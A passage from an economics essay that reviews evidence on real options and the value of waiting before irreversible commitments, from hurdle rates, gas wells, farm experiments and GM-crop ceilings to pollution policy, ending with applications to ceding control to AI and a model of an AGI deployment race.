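The first of these results gives little reason to prefer bargaining to the value of waiting as an explanation. In McDonald's examples with an interest rate of 8%, a volatility of 30% and no growth, the best wedge falls from 9.8 points for a project with a discount rate of 5% to 7.6 points for one with a discount rate of 12%. Inertia would produce the same pattern, because a firm that always uses a 15% hurdle rate has a larger wedge when its cost of capital is low.

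The second result is harder to reconcile with Gormsen and Huber. In industries that mainly sell to other businesses, Barry finds smaller wedges where firms charge higher markups, whereas Gormsen and Huber find larger wedges at firms with more market power. The samples differ, and the surveys include many private companies. Still, two careful studies find opposite effects, so it would be unwise to subtract a fixed amount for market power and treat the rest as an irreversibility premium.

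Barry also finds larger wedges at firms whose assets are harder for others to use, as measured by the same Kim and Kung index. Under the theory of waiting, irreversibility would explain this, but Barry's explanation is that firms negotiate harder over specialised assets, which have few other buyers or sellers. Bargaining is less likely to explain Gormsen and Huber's interaction, because a firm's machinery does not become more specialised when its share price becomes more volatile. It could still do so, since the bargaining model also predicts larger wedges when project values are more uncertain.

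On three of the surveys, Barry and his co-authors asked finance chiefs why their hurdle rate was above their cost of capital, and allowed several answers. About 60% wanted to prioritise the best projects, and more than half cited risk or uncertainty about the cost of capital. Barry and his co-authors do not claim that most firms choose high hurdle rates to bargain. But the bargaining advantage exists whatever the original reason was, so it may explain why high hurdle rates survive even if it does not explain how they began. Franklin reports in *New research shows how firms use hurdle rates differently in practice* that a version of the study accepted by the *Journal of Financial Economics* adds evidence from mergers.

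### Correcting for optimistic forecasts

Employees who want approval for a project tend to exaggerate its prospects, and head office may raise the hurdle rate to compensate. If projects forecast to return 12% usually return 9%, a firm with a 9% cost of capital should set its hurdle rate at 12%. The three-point gap would have nothing to do with the value of waiting, and the firm would not really be demanding more than its cost of capital.

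Two studies offer evidence against this explanation, but neither rules it out. Jagannathan and colleagues (2011) tested whether firms add a constant amount to their hurdle rates beyond what their cost of capital and the five characteristics account for. They estimated this amount at 1.4 points, which was not statistically different from zero, and concluded that firms make no general correction for optimism. But the standard error was 2.2 points, so the true figure could easily be four or five. The estimate also describes a firm that scores zero on all five characteristics, which is impossible because two of the scales start at one.

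Barry found that firms' returns on invested capital were typically several points above their cost of capital, which suggests that high hurdle rates do more than cancel out exaggerated forecasts. The share of observations also jumped sharply at the hurdle rate, from 3.5% in the half-point just below it to about 9% in the half-point just above. There was no similar jump at the cost of capital, so hurdle rates clearly matter to how firms choose or manage their projects. However, these returns are averages over everything a firm owns. A firm could earn well above its cost of capital overall while its weakest new projects, which only just passed the hurdle, earn no more than that cost.

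Firms may also need to correct for errors in estimating their cost of capital. If the true figure is 10% but a firm's estimate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the firm will value a permanent income of $10 a year at either $125 or $83. The average is $104, when the correct value is $100. Hendrik Bessembinder and Décaire, whom Barry cites, find that this kind of error leads firms to invest too much. A slightly higher hurdle rate would offset it.

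### How large the option share could be

No study has estimated how much of the average gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital is an irreversibility premium. The regressions in the 2011 paper explain differences between firms, and Gormsen and Huber's test explains changes within firms, so both are consistent with a share close to zero.

Gormsen and Huber's other results suggest a rough upper limit on how much of the US wedge irreversibility could explain. They estimate that the average wedge was five points in 2020, up 2.5 points since 2002. Slow revision of hurdle rates accounts for more than half of that increase, or at least 1.25 points, which is about a quarter of the wedge. That leaves at most three-quarters for irreversibility and every other deliberate reason combined.

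Applying different shares to the average corrected wedge of 3.1 points gives these irreversibility premiums on a $100 project, at a cost of capital of 8.43%:

| Share of the wedge due to irreversibility | Premium if the income lasts forever | Premium if it lasts seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | $9 | $3 |
| 50% | $18 | $5 |
| 75% | $27 | $8 |
| 100% | $36 | $11 |

Even the premium in the bottom row is far below the $100 in the theory's base case. The average may also overstate the typical firm's wedge. In figures that Huber gave to Wood for the firms that include all overhead in their forecasts, the median wedge is two points. At least a tenth of these firms have no wedge, and only 5% have one above five points. With a cost of capital of 8.43%, a firm with a five-point wedge requires a permanent income to be worth 1.59 times its cost. So very few of these firms require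 close to twice the cost, whatever their reasons.

The upper limit could be too low if other influences reduce hurdle rates. A firm might add four points because a project is irreversible, then subtract two because a rival may act first or because the project could open a new market. Its wedge would be two points, half its irreversibility premium. Meier and Tarhan found that some firms use lower hurdle rates for strategic projects, but nobody has measured how much this reduces their wedges.

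## Field and laboratory evidence on when people commit irreversibly

Several economists have used records of construction, mining and drilling to study when firms commit money they cannot get back, since hurdle rates don't show when firms invest. Others have run experiments in which they can calculate how long people ought to wait.

Most of the field studies find that people wait longer when the future is more uncertain. There is much less evidence on two other questions that are easy to confuse with this one: whether people wait about as long as the theory recommends, and how much more than its cost a project is worth when they commit. Only one set of field data, from gas wells in Oklahoma, gives a multiple of cost that we can compare directly with the theory's factor of two.

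### Land and condominiums

The owner of an empty lot can build now or wait to see what kind of building will pay best. If buyers understand this, they should pay more for a lot than it would be worth if construction had to start immediately. Laura Quigg tested this idea in 1993 with about 2,700 sales of undeveloped land in Seattle in the late 1970s. She estimated each lot's value if its owner built at once and its value if the owner could wait. The second estimate predicted sale prices better. On average, the right to wait made up 6% of the land's value.

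Quigg's 6% is a share of the land's value, while the theory's 100% premium is how far a building's value should exceed its cost before the owner builds. Suppose a building costs $100 and would be worth $161 today. In the base case, building now gains $61, while the right to build is worth about $65, so the right to wait makes up about 6% of the land's value. The owner should still wait until the building is worth $200. Quigg's 6% is therefore consistent with a multiple of two, but also with many other multiples, because the percentage depends on how close each lot is to its threshold.

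Owners can tear down a house and build a better one. Clapp, Salavei Bardos and Wong estimated the value of this right in *Empirical estimation of the option premium for residential redevelopment*, using more than 162,000 property sales in 53 Connecticut towns between 1994 and 2007. By a conservative estimate, the value was clearly above zero in about 20% of the towns.

Land prices show that buyers value the right to wait, but they don't show whether owners use it well. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) instead studied when developers chose to build, using 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of returns was one standard deviation higher, developers were 13% less likely to start building. A 9% fall in property prices had about the same effect.

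Developers who disliked risk would also delay in uncertain times. To separate risk aversion from the value of waiting, Bulan and her co-authors compared projects with different numbers of potential competitors nearby. A nearby rival makes waiting less valuable without making a project's risks more acceptable to a developer who dislikes risk. *The Equilibrium of a Real Options Bargaining*, a study of gas exploration in Alberta, summarises the Vancouver result as showing that greater competition cancelled the effect of risk on investment. In the 2009 article, this applied to project-specific risks rather than market-wide risks.

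### Mines

Shutting a mine and reopening it later both cost money, so an owner may do better to accept losses for a while in case the price recovers. Moel and Tufano (*When Are Real Options Exercised?*, 2002) tracked the yearly opening and closing decisions of 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They found that real options theory described these decisions well. But a firm's decision to shut a mine also depended on managerial factors that the theory ignores, so two firms with identical mines might have closed them at different times.

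Uncertainty doesn't always delay investment. In copper mining, greater uncertainty has encouraged investment and lowered the copper price at which firms went ahead with many mines. Copper mines take years to build, and Bar-Ilan and Strange's model predicts that uncertainty can speed up investment in projects that take a long time to build.

### Oil wells

Oil drilling is a good test of the theory because option prices provide a forecast of oil price volatility. The price of an option on oil futures depends on how far traders expect the oil price to move. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared these forecasts with drilling in Texas. When expected volatility changed, firms adjusted their drilling by about as much as was optimal in Kellogg's model. These forecasts also explained firms' behaviour better than measures based on past price movements, and ignoring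 changes in volatility would have cost firms a significant amount.

With more recent data, Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, also found that uncertainty about oil prices significantly reduced drilling. They used weekly counts of the rigs drilling for oil in the United States since 2012, when horizontal drilling and fracking were widespread. Weekly counts make it easier than monthly ones to tell whether uncertainty changed drilling or something else changed both.

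A firm can respond correctly to a change in volatility and still use the wrong threshold. Suppose a rise in volatility should raise the required multiple from 1.5 to 1.7. A firm that raises it from 1.2 to 1.4 adjusts by the right amount but drills too early both before and after. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017), in *Real Option Exercise*, note that neither Kellogg nor Moel and Tufano could calculate how much value firms lost by departing from the timing the theory recommends.

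### Gas wells and the size of the multiple

Décaire and his co-authors had data that allowed this calculation. In Oklahoma's shale gas fields, each drilling unit covers one square mile. Once a firm has a producing well on a unit, it keeps the right to drill there for as long as that well produces, usually 20 to 40 years. It can add up to seven more wells whenever it likes. Each costs nearly $5 million, which the firm cannot recover. The researchers could therefore see the opportunities that firms left unused as well as the ones they took.

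A later version of the study, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2019; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2020), covers 2,853 units and 159 firms from 2005 to 2016. Firms had drilled additional wells on 680 of the units by the end of the period. Firms were 14% less likely to start drilling on a given unit in a given month when the expected volatility of gas prices was one standard deviation (about four percentage points) higher. They were 26% more likely to start when the gas price was one standard deviation higher. The volatility effect is somewhat uncertain, because it shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers isolated the influence of rivals' drilling.

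To compare this timing with the theory, they estimated the value of each new well from the output of the first well on the unit, the futures price of gas, and typical royalties and running costs. They then used the standard option formula to find the value at which the firm should drill. With a discount rate of 10%, the average well cost $4.74 million and was worth $6.66 million when the firm drilled it, while the average threshold was $7.08 million. Dividing the average values and thresholds by the average cost gives these multiples:

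| Version of the study | Discount rate | Multiple when firms drilled | Multiple recommended by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft, one gas field | 10% | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| 2019 version, all of Oklahoma | 7.5% | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| 2019 version, all of Oklahoma | 10% | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| 2019 version, all of Oklahoma | 12.5% | 1.32 | 1.38 |

Firms drilled somewhat too early in every row, but even the recommended multiples are well below two, mainly because waiting is expensive. Décaire and colleagues expected no growth in gas prices, so at a 10% discount rate a firm that delays loses 10% of the well's value each year, compared with 4% in the base case.

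A multiple of 1.40 is still demanding for such a short-lived project. Output from these wells falls by about 27% a year, so McDonald's formula for hurdle rates gives a yearly return of:

−27% + (10% + 27%) × 1.40 = 25%

This return is 15 points above the assumed cost of capital, or about five times the average wedge that Gormsen and Huber found. It is an average, though, and firms may well have accepted less on their weakest wells.

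### How much the gas firms lost

The abstract of the 2017 draft overstates how much firms lose by drilling too early, which it puts at "52% of option value." That figure compares the average profit from drilling immediately, $1.25 million, with the $2.58 million that a firm would make at the recommended threshold. But a firm would have to wait for the larger profit and might never get it. With the draft's average figures, the standard formula gives the right to drill a value of about $1.45 million, so drilling immediately sacrifices about 15% of it.

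The loss is smaller in the 2019 data. For a well with the median cost, value and threshold, drilling immediately gains $1.35 million, while the right to drill is worth $1.52 million, so a firm that drills keeps 89% of the option's value. This fits McDonald's finding that a wide range of thresholds works fairly well. However, wells varied a great deal, and firms lost much more on those they drilled far too early.

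The response to volatility is better evidence that firms value waiting than the average multiple of 1.40, which does not show that firms were holding out for a 40% profit. Suppose a firm drills whenever it expects any profit. If the first well on a unit turns out to be excellent, the next may be worth twice its cost from the start. The firm drills it at once, and the data show a multiple of 2 even though the firm never considered the value of waiting. The data also include wells that were worth less than their cost when firms drilled them.

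The recommended multiple also depends on the model. When Décaire and colleagues applied a version of Kellogg's model to the gas wells, it implied that firms should not drill unless gas cost almost $10 per thousand cubic feet, even at the lowest volatility, while the average futures price was $4.56. They concluded that the model could not give reasonable thresholds at the prices firms faced, although both models suggest that firms drilled too early.

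### Learning from neighbours

Information from neighboring wells may have justified drilling some wells that seemed premature. When a rival drills, public filings show the well's depth and the fracking methods used. A one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' drilling on adjacent units made a firm between 11% and 38% more likely to drill on its own unit.

Neighbouring firms might also drill at the same time simply because they share the same good rock. To rule this out, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that firms cannot drill everywhere at once and tend to start with their best sites. If two rivals have equally valuable sites next to yours, but the first rival owns nothing better and the second owns four better sites, the first will probably drill sooner, for reasons unrelated to your land. Firms did drill earlier when the neighbouring site ranked high among the rival's own sites, and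 they responded most strongly to experienced rivals.

New wells near rivals' recent wells also produced about 14% more than the first well on the unit had suggested. If firms expected this extra output, fewer of them were drilling too early. Among wells with rival activity nearby, the share that firms drilled below the recommended threshold falls from 57% to 44% when the forecast includes the extra output.

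Firms may also wait to learn from their neighbours. Décaire and Wittry (2022), in *Learning and Investment*, study 8,725 drilling opportunities in Oklahoma and Louisiana, starting from a theory in which each firm would like its neighbours to drill first and reveal what they find. If every firm reasons this way, they all delay. Governments and hospitals could likewise delay handing control to AI if each would rather see how a handover goes elsewhere first, although a competitor's early success could also push them to hurry.

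### Students in the laboratory

In the field, researchers have to estimate what a project was worth and what the firm knew about it. In an experiment, they set both, so they can judge more confidently whether someone committed too early.

Yavas and Sirmans (2005), in *Real Options*, found that most participants invested too early and failed to recognise the benefit of waiting. According to a summary by Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff, in *Does timing matter?*, the participants were 114 students, but when they had to compete with other investors for an opportunity, the amounts they were willing to pay included something for the right to wait. People may therefore pay for flexibility without using it well, which is a reason to be cautious about treating land prices as evidence of good timing.

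*Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) used a game very close to McDonald and Siegel's model. Players watched a project's value move randomly and chose when to pay a fixed cost to seize it. The opportunity could disappear at any moment. The researchers varied the growth rate, the volatility and the risk of losing the opportunity, so that the best multiple of the cost at which to invest was low in one version, medium in two and high in another.

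When the best multiple was low, the players (69 students, according to Ihli and colleagues) invested close to it on average. In the other versions they invested too early. They still waited for a higher multiple when the best multiple was higher, and by the last 20 rounds their thresholds were close to the best ones. They seem to have learned by noticing their mistakes after each round.

Competition can remove this sensitivity to risk. In similar games, changes in growth and volatility significantly affected the values at which people invested when they had no rivals, but not when three players competed for one project.

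### Farmers and entrepreneurs

Students may not behave like people who invest for a living. Maart and Mußhoff (2011), in *Optimal Timing of Farmland Investment*, recruited 106 farmers at an agricultural trade fair in Germany. Each received €10 for taking part and played 20 rounds, for a total of 2,120 decisions.

In each round, a farmer had 10,000 points and could invest them once over ten periods. The project was worth 10,000 points at the start, and its value rose or fell by 2,000 each period with equal probability. A farmer who invested received the project's value in the next period, while savings earned 10% interest per period, so the project broke even at 11,000 points. In theory, a risk-neutral farmer should at first wait until the project is worth about 14,400 points, or 1.3 times the break-even value. This threshold falls as the deadline approaches, reaching 11,000 in the last period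 in which the farmer can invest.

The farmers waited longer than the textbook rule recommends, but not as long as options theory recommends. With practice, they came closer to options theory. The project was described as farmland in half of the rounds and as a coin-tossing game in the other half, but this made no significant difference.

Ihli and colleagues gave farmers a similar choice about an irrigation system that cost €10,000. It would initially earn €1,200 a year, which is worth €12,000 at 10% interest if it continues forever. This income rose or fell by €200 each year. After the farmer invested, it changed once more and then stayed fixed. Neither theory predicted the farmers' choices exactly, but options theory did better, and the farmers again learned to give more weight to the value of waiting.

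Investing early in this game can also be either a serious mistake or a trivial one. Investing immediately gains €909 on average, while the best plan gains about €1,740. In the early years, that plan is to wait until the system is worth €16,000. But a farmer who invests after one year, if the value reaches €14,000, loses only about 4% of the option's value at that point. A finding that most people invest too early therefore means little unless we also know how much they lose by it.

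People tend to give up projects too late, however. In the second half of the irrigation experiment, farmers already owned a system that earned €400 a year and could sell it for €5,000. The income was worth only €4,000, so the textbook rule was to sell. Under options theory, they should keep it longer in case the income recovers.

*Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, by Musshoff, Odening and colleagues, tested this kind of choice with farmers. Ihli and colleagues report that the 63 farmers in the experiment behaved more as options theory predicts than as the textbook rule predicts, but held on even longer than options theory recommends. Sandri and colleagues had found the same in 2010 with 15 high-tech entrepreneurs and 84 other people, mostly students. Both the entrepreneurs and the others continued projects after they should have stopped.

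The experiments suggest that people commit too early and give up too late. If they treated AI systems the same way, they would hand over control too soon and be slow to take it back even while they still could. This is speculative, since none of the experiments involved authority or AI. The evidence that practice corrects mistakes also comes mainly from decisions to invest.

### Stakes, repetition, prices and losses

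People can practise a decision only if it recurs. Oprea's students had room to improve until their last 20 rounds, and Maart and Mußhoff's farmers each played 20 rounds. Gas companies also make similar decisions many times, and they can learn from their neighbours' wells. A society that irreversibly ceded control over its courts or its army would not get a second chance. People might still learn from smaller handovers, but only if those resembled the large one closely enough.

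Participants in the experiments also risked only points or modest sums, so they may have invested early out of boredom or curiosity. The gas companies risked far more money, but a $4.7 million well is a minor decision for a firm that owns hundreds of sites. None of these studies shows how people behave when a single choice could ruin them.

The field studies of waiting mostly concern land, metals, oil and gas because researchers can estimate their value. Firms in these industries can also see market prices every day, and oil and gas companies can look up a forecast of volatility, which makes it easier to decide how long to wait. Ceding control to AI has no market price, so people might respond much less accurately to changes in the risk, or not notice them.

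Losses in these studies are limited, as in the standard model. A farmer who buys the irrigation system in the first year ends up with an asset worth either €10,000 or €14,000, so at worst the farmer loses a year's interest on €10,000. When losses are limited in this way, it can be reasonable to invest a little early and move on to the next decision.

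## Public decisions that have used option multiples

Unlike a gas company, which knows what a well costs before it drills, a government that approves a new crop doesn't know how much harm the crop may do to the countryside, and some of that harm could be permanent. A group of agricultural economists therefore estimated the crop's benefit and divided it by the option multiple to get the largest irreversible harm that the benefit could justify. The studies below are academic exercises, and none reports that a government adopted the result as a rule.

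### Sugar beet and the EU moratorium

In 1998 the European Union effectively stopped approving genetically modified crops. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, asked whether this was the right decision for a sugar beet that tolerates a broad-spectrum weedkiller. The beet would make weed control cheaper, but its genes might spread to wild relatives, and a later ban could not reverse that spread.

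They sorted the beet's effects by whether they would stop when farmers stopped planting it. Farm profits would stop, so they are reversible. Damage to biodiversity might not. The beet would also bring some irreversible benefits, because farmers would use less pesticide and burn less diesel. The rule is then:

largest tolerable harm = irreversible benefits + reversible benefits/option multiple

The reversible benefits came from a model of the sugar market. Demont and colleagues assumed that up to 75% of the beet area would switch, at half the speed at which American farmers took up modified soybeans. For the multiple, they needed the growth and volatility of the benefits, which they estimated from sugar-beet gross margins (revenue minus variable costs) between 1973 and 1995. They used a risk-free interest rate of 4.5% and a required return of 10.5%. For the average EU hectare, the result was:

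1.59 + 199/1.67 = €121 a year

Some of the results by country were:

| | Reversible benefit per hectare per year | Option multiple | Largest tolerable harm per hectare per year | The same, per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €179 | 1.25 | €145 | €1.09 |
| Germany | €179 | 1.36 | €134 | €0.75 |
| United Kingdom | €127 | 1.76 | €74 | €0.24 |
| Spain | €252 | 2.10 | €121 | €0.48 |
| Finland | €251 | 3.69 | €69 | €0.46 |
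| EU, average of national multiples | €199 | 1.67 | €121 | €0.69 |
| EU, margins pooled first | €199 | 1.04 | €192 | €1.10 |

Finland would gain more per hectare than France, but it could tolerate less than half as much harm because its multiple is almost three times as high.

Across the EU, the ceiling was €103 million a year, while the moratorium cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits. Demont and colleagues concluded that the moratorium was correct if the average household valued the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more. They doubted that households would accept the loss of biodiversity for less than that.

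Two years later, in their chapter *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), the same three economists reported the same range of ceilings, from €50 to €212 per hectare, but interpreted it the opposite way, calling it questionable whether the environmental cost would exceed them. The calculation cannot settle which view is right, because it sets a ceiling on the harm without measuring it. A later conference paper on maize, co-written by Demont, explains that it calculates a ceiling because data on irreversible costs are scarce.

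### Insect-resistant and weedkiller-tolerant maize

*The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)* (Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen, 2007) applied the method to Bt maize, which produces its own insecticide, and to maize that tolerates a weedkiller. The yields and costs of Bt maize came from field trials in France, and the volatility again came from past gross margins.

Bt maize would have brought France about €62 million a year, including farm subsidies, and the ceiling on acceptable irreversible harm was about €54 million, which implies a multiple of 1.1 to 1.2. For the Netherlands, the multiple was about 5.5, so each euro of irreversible harm required €5.50 of benefits. The Dutch multiple for sugar beet was only 1.31. The gap more likely reflects how much Dutch maize margins had moved in the past than a fourfold difference in how much caution irreversible harm from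 the two crops deserves.

For Bt maize, the ceiling was at least 72 times the irreversible benefits of using less insecticide and fuel. Wesseler and colleagues doubted that the harm would reach it, arguing that modified maize and pesticides have similar effects on health and the environment.

This comparison is weak. In the French trials, Bt maize saved 35 grams of insecticide per hectare, which is worth about two cents at the study's price for pesticide damage. Almost any ceiling would look high next to two cents, and the amount of insecticide saved is a poor guide to whether genes will spread.

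The ceiling was below €1 a year per person in every country, and Wesseler and colleagues expected people to be willing to pay more than that, presumably to avoid modified maize. They called this a dilemma for decision makers, because the national totals supported introducing the maize at once but the per-person figures supported delay.

### Objections to the crop ceilings

The most serious problem is that these studies use the volatility of farm profits. The public was worried about environmental uncertainty, which the formula for the multiple leaves out by treating the harm as a known amount.

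Suppose a crop brings a steady €150 per hectare a year. With no volatility or growth, its multiple is 1 at the interest rates in the beet study, so the ceiling on harm is also €150. The crop is equally likely to do no permanent harm or permanent harm of €200 a year. The average harm is €100, so the crop passes. But if one more year of trials would show whether the crop is harmful, waiting is better. At 10.5%, releasing the crop now is worth 50/0.105, or €476 per hectare. Waiting gives an even chance of releasing a harmless crop a year later, which is worth €646 today.

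Demont and colleagues acknowledge that the harm is highly uncertain, but argue that this matters less when they solve for the harm instead of assuming a figure for it. That is true of the ceiling itself, but anyone who uses the ceiling still has to compare it with an estimate of the harm, and then the uncertainty matters as much as before.

The multiple also depends on who is deciding. If analysts pool the margins of all EU countries, good years in one offset bad years in another, and the multiple falls from 1.67 to 1.04. This choice alone changes the tolerable harm from the beet by €60 million a year. Demont and colleagues preferred 1.67 because the EU decides by the weighted votes of its members.

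A required return of 10.5% is normal for a risky business but high for a permanent loss of biodiversity. At that rate, a loss of €121 a year forever counts as €1,152 today. If society discounted the loss at 4%, only €46 a year would reach the same total, and the ceiling per household would fall from €0.69 to €0.26.

The high return also lowers the multiple, as it did for the gas wells. If nobody expected margins to grow, a multiple of 1.67 would correspond to a volatility of about 32%. In the base case, where the interest rate and the cost of waiting are both 4%, the same volatility would give a multiple of almost 3.

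On the other hand, Demont and colleagues note that their ceiling would be higher if they had assumed mean reversion in margins.

Finally, the people who gain from the crop are not the people who bear the harm. The EU fixed sugar prices, so consumers would gain nothing from cheaper beet. The ceiling of €0.69 per household equals €369 per beet farmer. Wesseler and colleagues accept that modified maize would not benefit everyone, and they regard the EU's rules on labelling and on growing modified crops near conventional ones as a form of compensation for people who object. They therefore describe the European Commission's decision to delay approvals until those rules were in place as wise but expensive. They estimate that France gave up about €310 million over five years, while Spain, which planted Bt maize early, gained €135 million.

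### How little governments have used the method

The EU therefore made new approvals depend on labelling, tracing and coexistence rules rather than a numerical ceiling. Economists have continued to calculate ceilings, as Wree and Sauer did in *High-Yielding Genetically Modified Wheat in Germany* for a wheat variety that could raise yields by about 28%.

Applied estimates are rare in environmental policy. The OECD guidance cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But the effect mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

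The same guidance describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The researchers estimated that committing before they could learn more cost people over 75% of their average willingness to pay. The sample was small and the question was hypothetical, but the result suggests that the value of learning can be large in some public choices, even if it was minor in Costa Rica.

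### When waiting also does permanent damage

Planting a modified crop may be irreversible, but a ban on it can be lifted at any time. Pollution is different because both acting and waiting can have permanent effects. Pindyck (1998) separates these effects in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company has a reason to wait before installing equipment to clean its smoke, because it cannot get the money back. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to act. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so following it can mean adopting a policy too early or too late.

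Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. For $2 billion, which it cannot recover, a government can end the emissions for good. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy prevents damage worth:

(300,000 × 20)/(0.04 × 0.06) = $2.5 billion

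The policy has a net present value of $500 million. But in ten years the government will learn whether the damage per ton is really $10 or $30, with equal probability, and if it is $10 the policy is not worth its cost. Waiting has these effects:

- It saves $1.33 billion on average, because the government pays later and only half of the time.
- It costs $1.24 billion on average in extra pollution, both during the ten years and afterwards if the government never acts.

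Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. If only 1% of the stock disappears each year, the extra pollution costs $1.49 billion and the government should act at once.

In this example, acting at once is better than waiting if the benefits are at least 1.34 times the cost, whichever decay rate applies. Longer-lasting damage doesn't lower that multiple. Slower decay raises the benefits from $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so the ratio of benefits to cost rises from 1.25, which is below the threshold, to 1.5, which is above it.

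The distinction matters for ceding control to AI, where delay could also do permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients before a treatment arrives. If this example is a guide, those deaths belong in the estimate of what people gain by acting sooner, and lowering the multiple as well would count them twice.

The multiple falls if the government can reverse the policy. If it can recover 90% of the $2 billion by cancelling the policy after ten years, acting at once is worth $98 million more than waiting, and the required multiple falls from 1.34 to 1.10. If it could recover less than 62.5%, the right to cancel would make no difference, because the government would not use it.

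A protective policy can be worth starting even when its benefits are below its total cost, like the widget factory that starts with $50 of research. Suppose a government can protect a rare habitat for one year for $100 million, and then permanently for another $100 million. Without protection this year, the habitat is lost. By next year, biologists will know whether it is worth $320 million or nothing, with equal probability. Ignoring interest, permanent protection is worth $160 million on average and costs $200 million, so a government that had to commit to all of it today would refuse. But one year of protection costs $100 million and gives an even chance of a $220 million gain, so it is worth $10 million on average after its cost. The option value favours action here because the loss of the habitat would be permanent, while the government can end the policy after a year.

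### Uncertainty, small steps and a corrected error

Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in Pindyck's example. If the damage per ton will turn out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Although the worst case is now worse, the government would adopt the policy in that case whether or not it had waited, and the average damage during the ten years is still $20 per ton. The advantage grows because spending $2 billion to stop a pollutant is a bigger mistake if the pollutant turns out to be harmless than if it does $10 of damage per ton. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

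The 1998 paper derives the usual formula for the case where the cost of damage keeps changing and the government can act at any time. With a volatility of 20%, the government should wait until each ton does $32 of damage a year, twice the $16 at which the policy breaks even. Pindyck assumed the 20% figure, which the 2001 paper justifies on the grounds that it implies a standard deviation of 200% over a century, in line with uncertainty about the cost of climate change.

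Pindyck also considered a government that could cut emissions in many small, permanent steps. The cheapest cuts come first, but every step must still meet the full multiple. So splitting an irreversible change into small irreversible steps doesn't by itself reduce the premium, unlike starting with a trial that people can end.

Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, reported that the published versions of both papers included incorrect solutions, and replaced them with numerical ones. The $32 result should still hold, because the problem reduces to McDonald and Siegel's when damage is proportional to the stock of pollution. The two-period example doesn't use the faulty method. The 2001 paper's multiples for damage that rises with the square of the stock are much less reliable.

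Other economists dispute the conclusion that uncertainty favours delay. Garcia questions Pindyck's assumption that the decision maker has full information, and finds that greater uncertainty makes it easier to justify protecting the environment. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, find that when both kinds of irreversibility are present, two thresholds should guide policy, one environmental and one economic; a single multiple cannot represent both.

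### When the prospect of learning favours the irreversible choice

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more should favour the choice they can reverse. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It holds for a simple choice between developing land and leaving it alone, but not for every choice. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) derived conditions under which it holds and others under which the opposite is true.

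An example shows how it can fail. A town can dump a load of waste in a lake, where it will stay forever, or pay $40 million to store it safely. The waste has a 50% chance of being toxic. If it is toxic, dumping it will do $100 million of harm unless the town builds a $50 million water filter next year.

If the town will never find out whether the waste is toxic, dumping it costs $50 million on average, with or without the filter, so the town should store it. If the town will learn the answer from tests before it has to decide on the filter, dumping costs only $25 million on average, because the town builds the filter only if it needs one. Dumping is then the better choice, even though it is irreversible.

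This is because the test results are useful only to a town that has already dumped its waste. In the OECD's forest example, by contrast, information about the trees is useless once someone has cut them down. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* states that, in general, the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher's version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The effect can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less consumption at one time in return for more at another.

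Climate policy is a disputed case. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so those conditions can't be used to determine whether expecting to learn more justifies larger or smaller emission cuts now. When they added learning to an empirical climate model, the best level of cuts today was lower for most of the values they tried. Like the town with its filter, a society that expects better information can plan to respond later, and only if necessary.

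Whether the condition holds for ceding control to AI depends on who could act on new information after the handover. If people could no longer change course, they would have little use for what they learned, so the prospect of learning more would be a reason to keep control for now. That reason is weaker if they could still limit the damage later, as the town can with its filter.

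## Models and recent cases of waiting in AI development

Economists have started to apply option reasoning to AI. In most of their models, the irreversible step is building, releasing or installing an AI system. Only one model covers who should be in control, and in that model people can take control back. The models also differ on whether the risk of a disaster makes AI developers slow down, and the result depends largely on what a rival does when one developer holds back.

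### A disaster that everyone shares

In the standard theory, a firm that fears preemption accepts a lower multiple but never invests at a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which a player would invest at a loss. Two countries or companies are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. Nobody can undo the deployment. The probability π that the system is safe rises the longer the players do safety research before deployment.

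If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player prefers to be first whenever πV is greater than I, however large the loss.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize for deploying first is 30, a disaster costs each player 100, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and coming second is worth −20. Each player expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy first than come second. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −186 and −200, and the advantage of being first is still 14.

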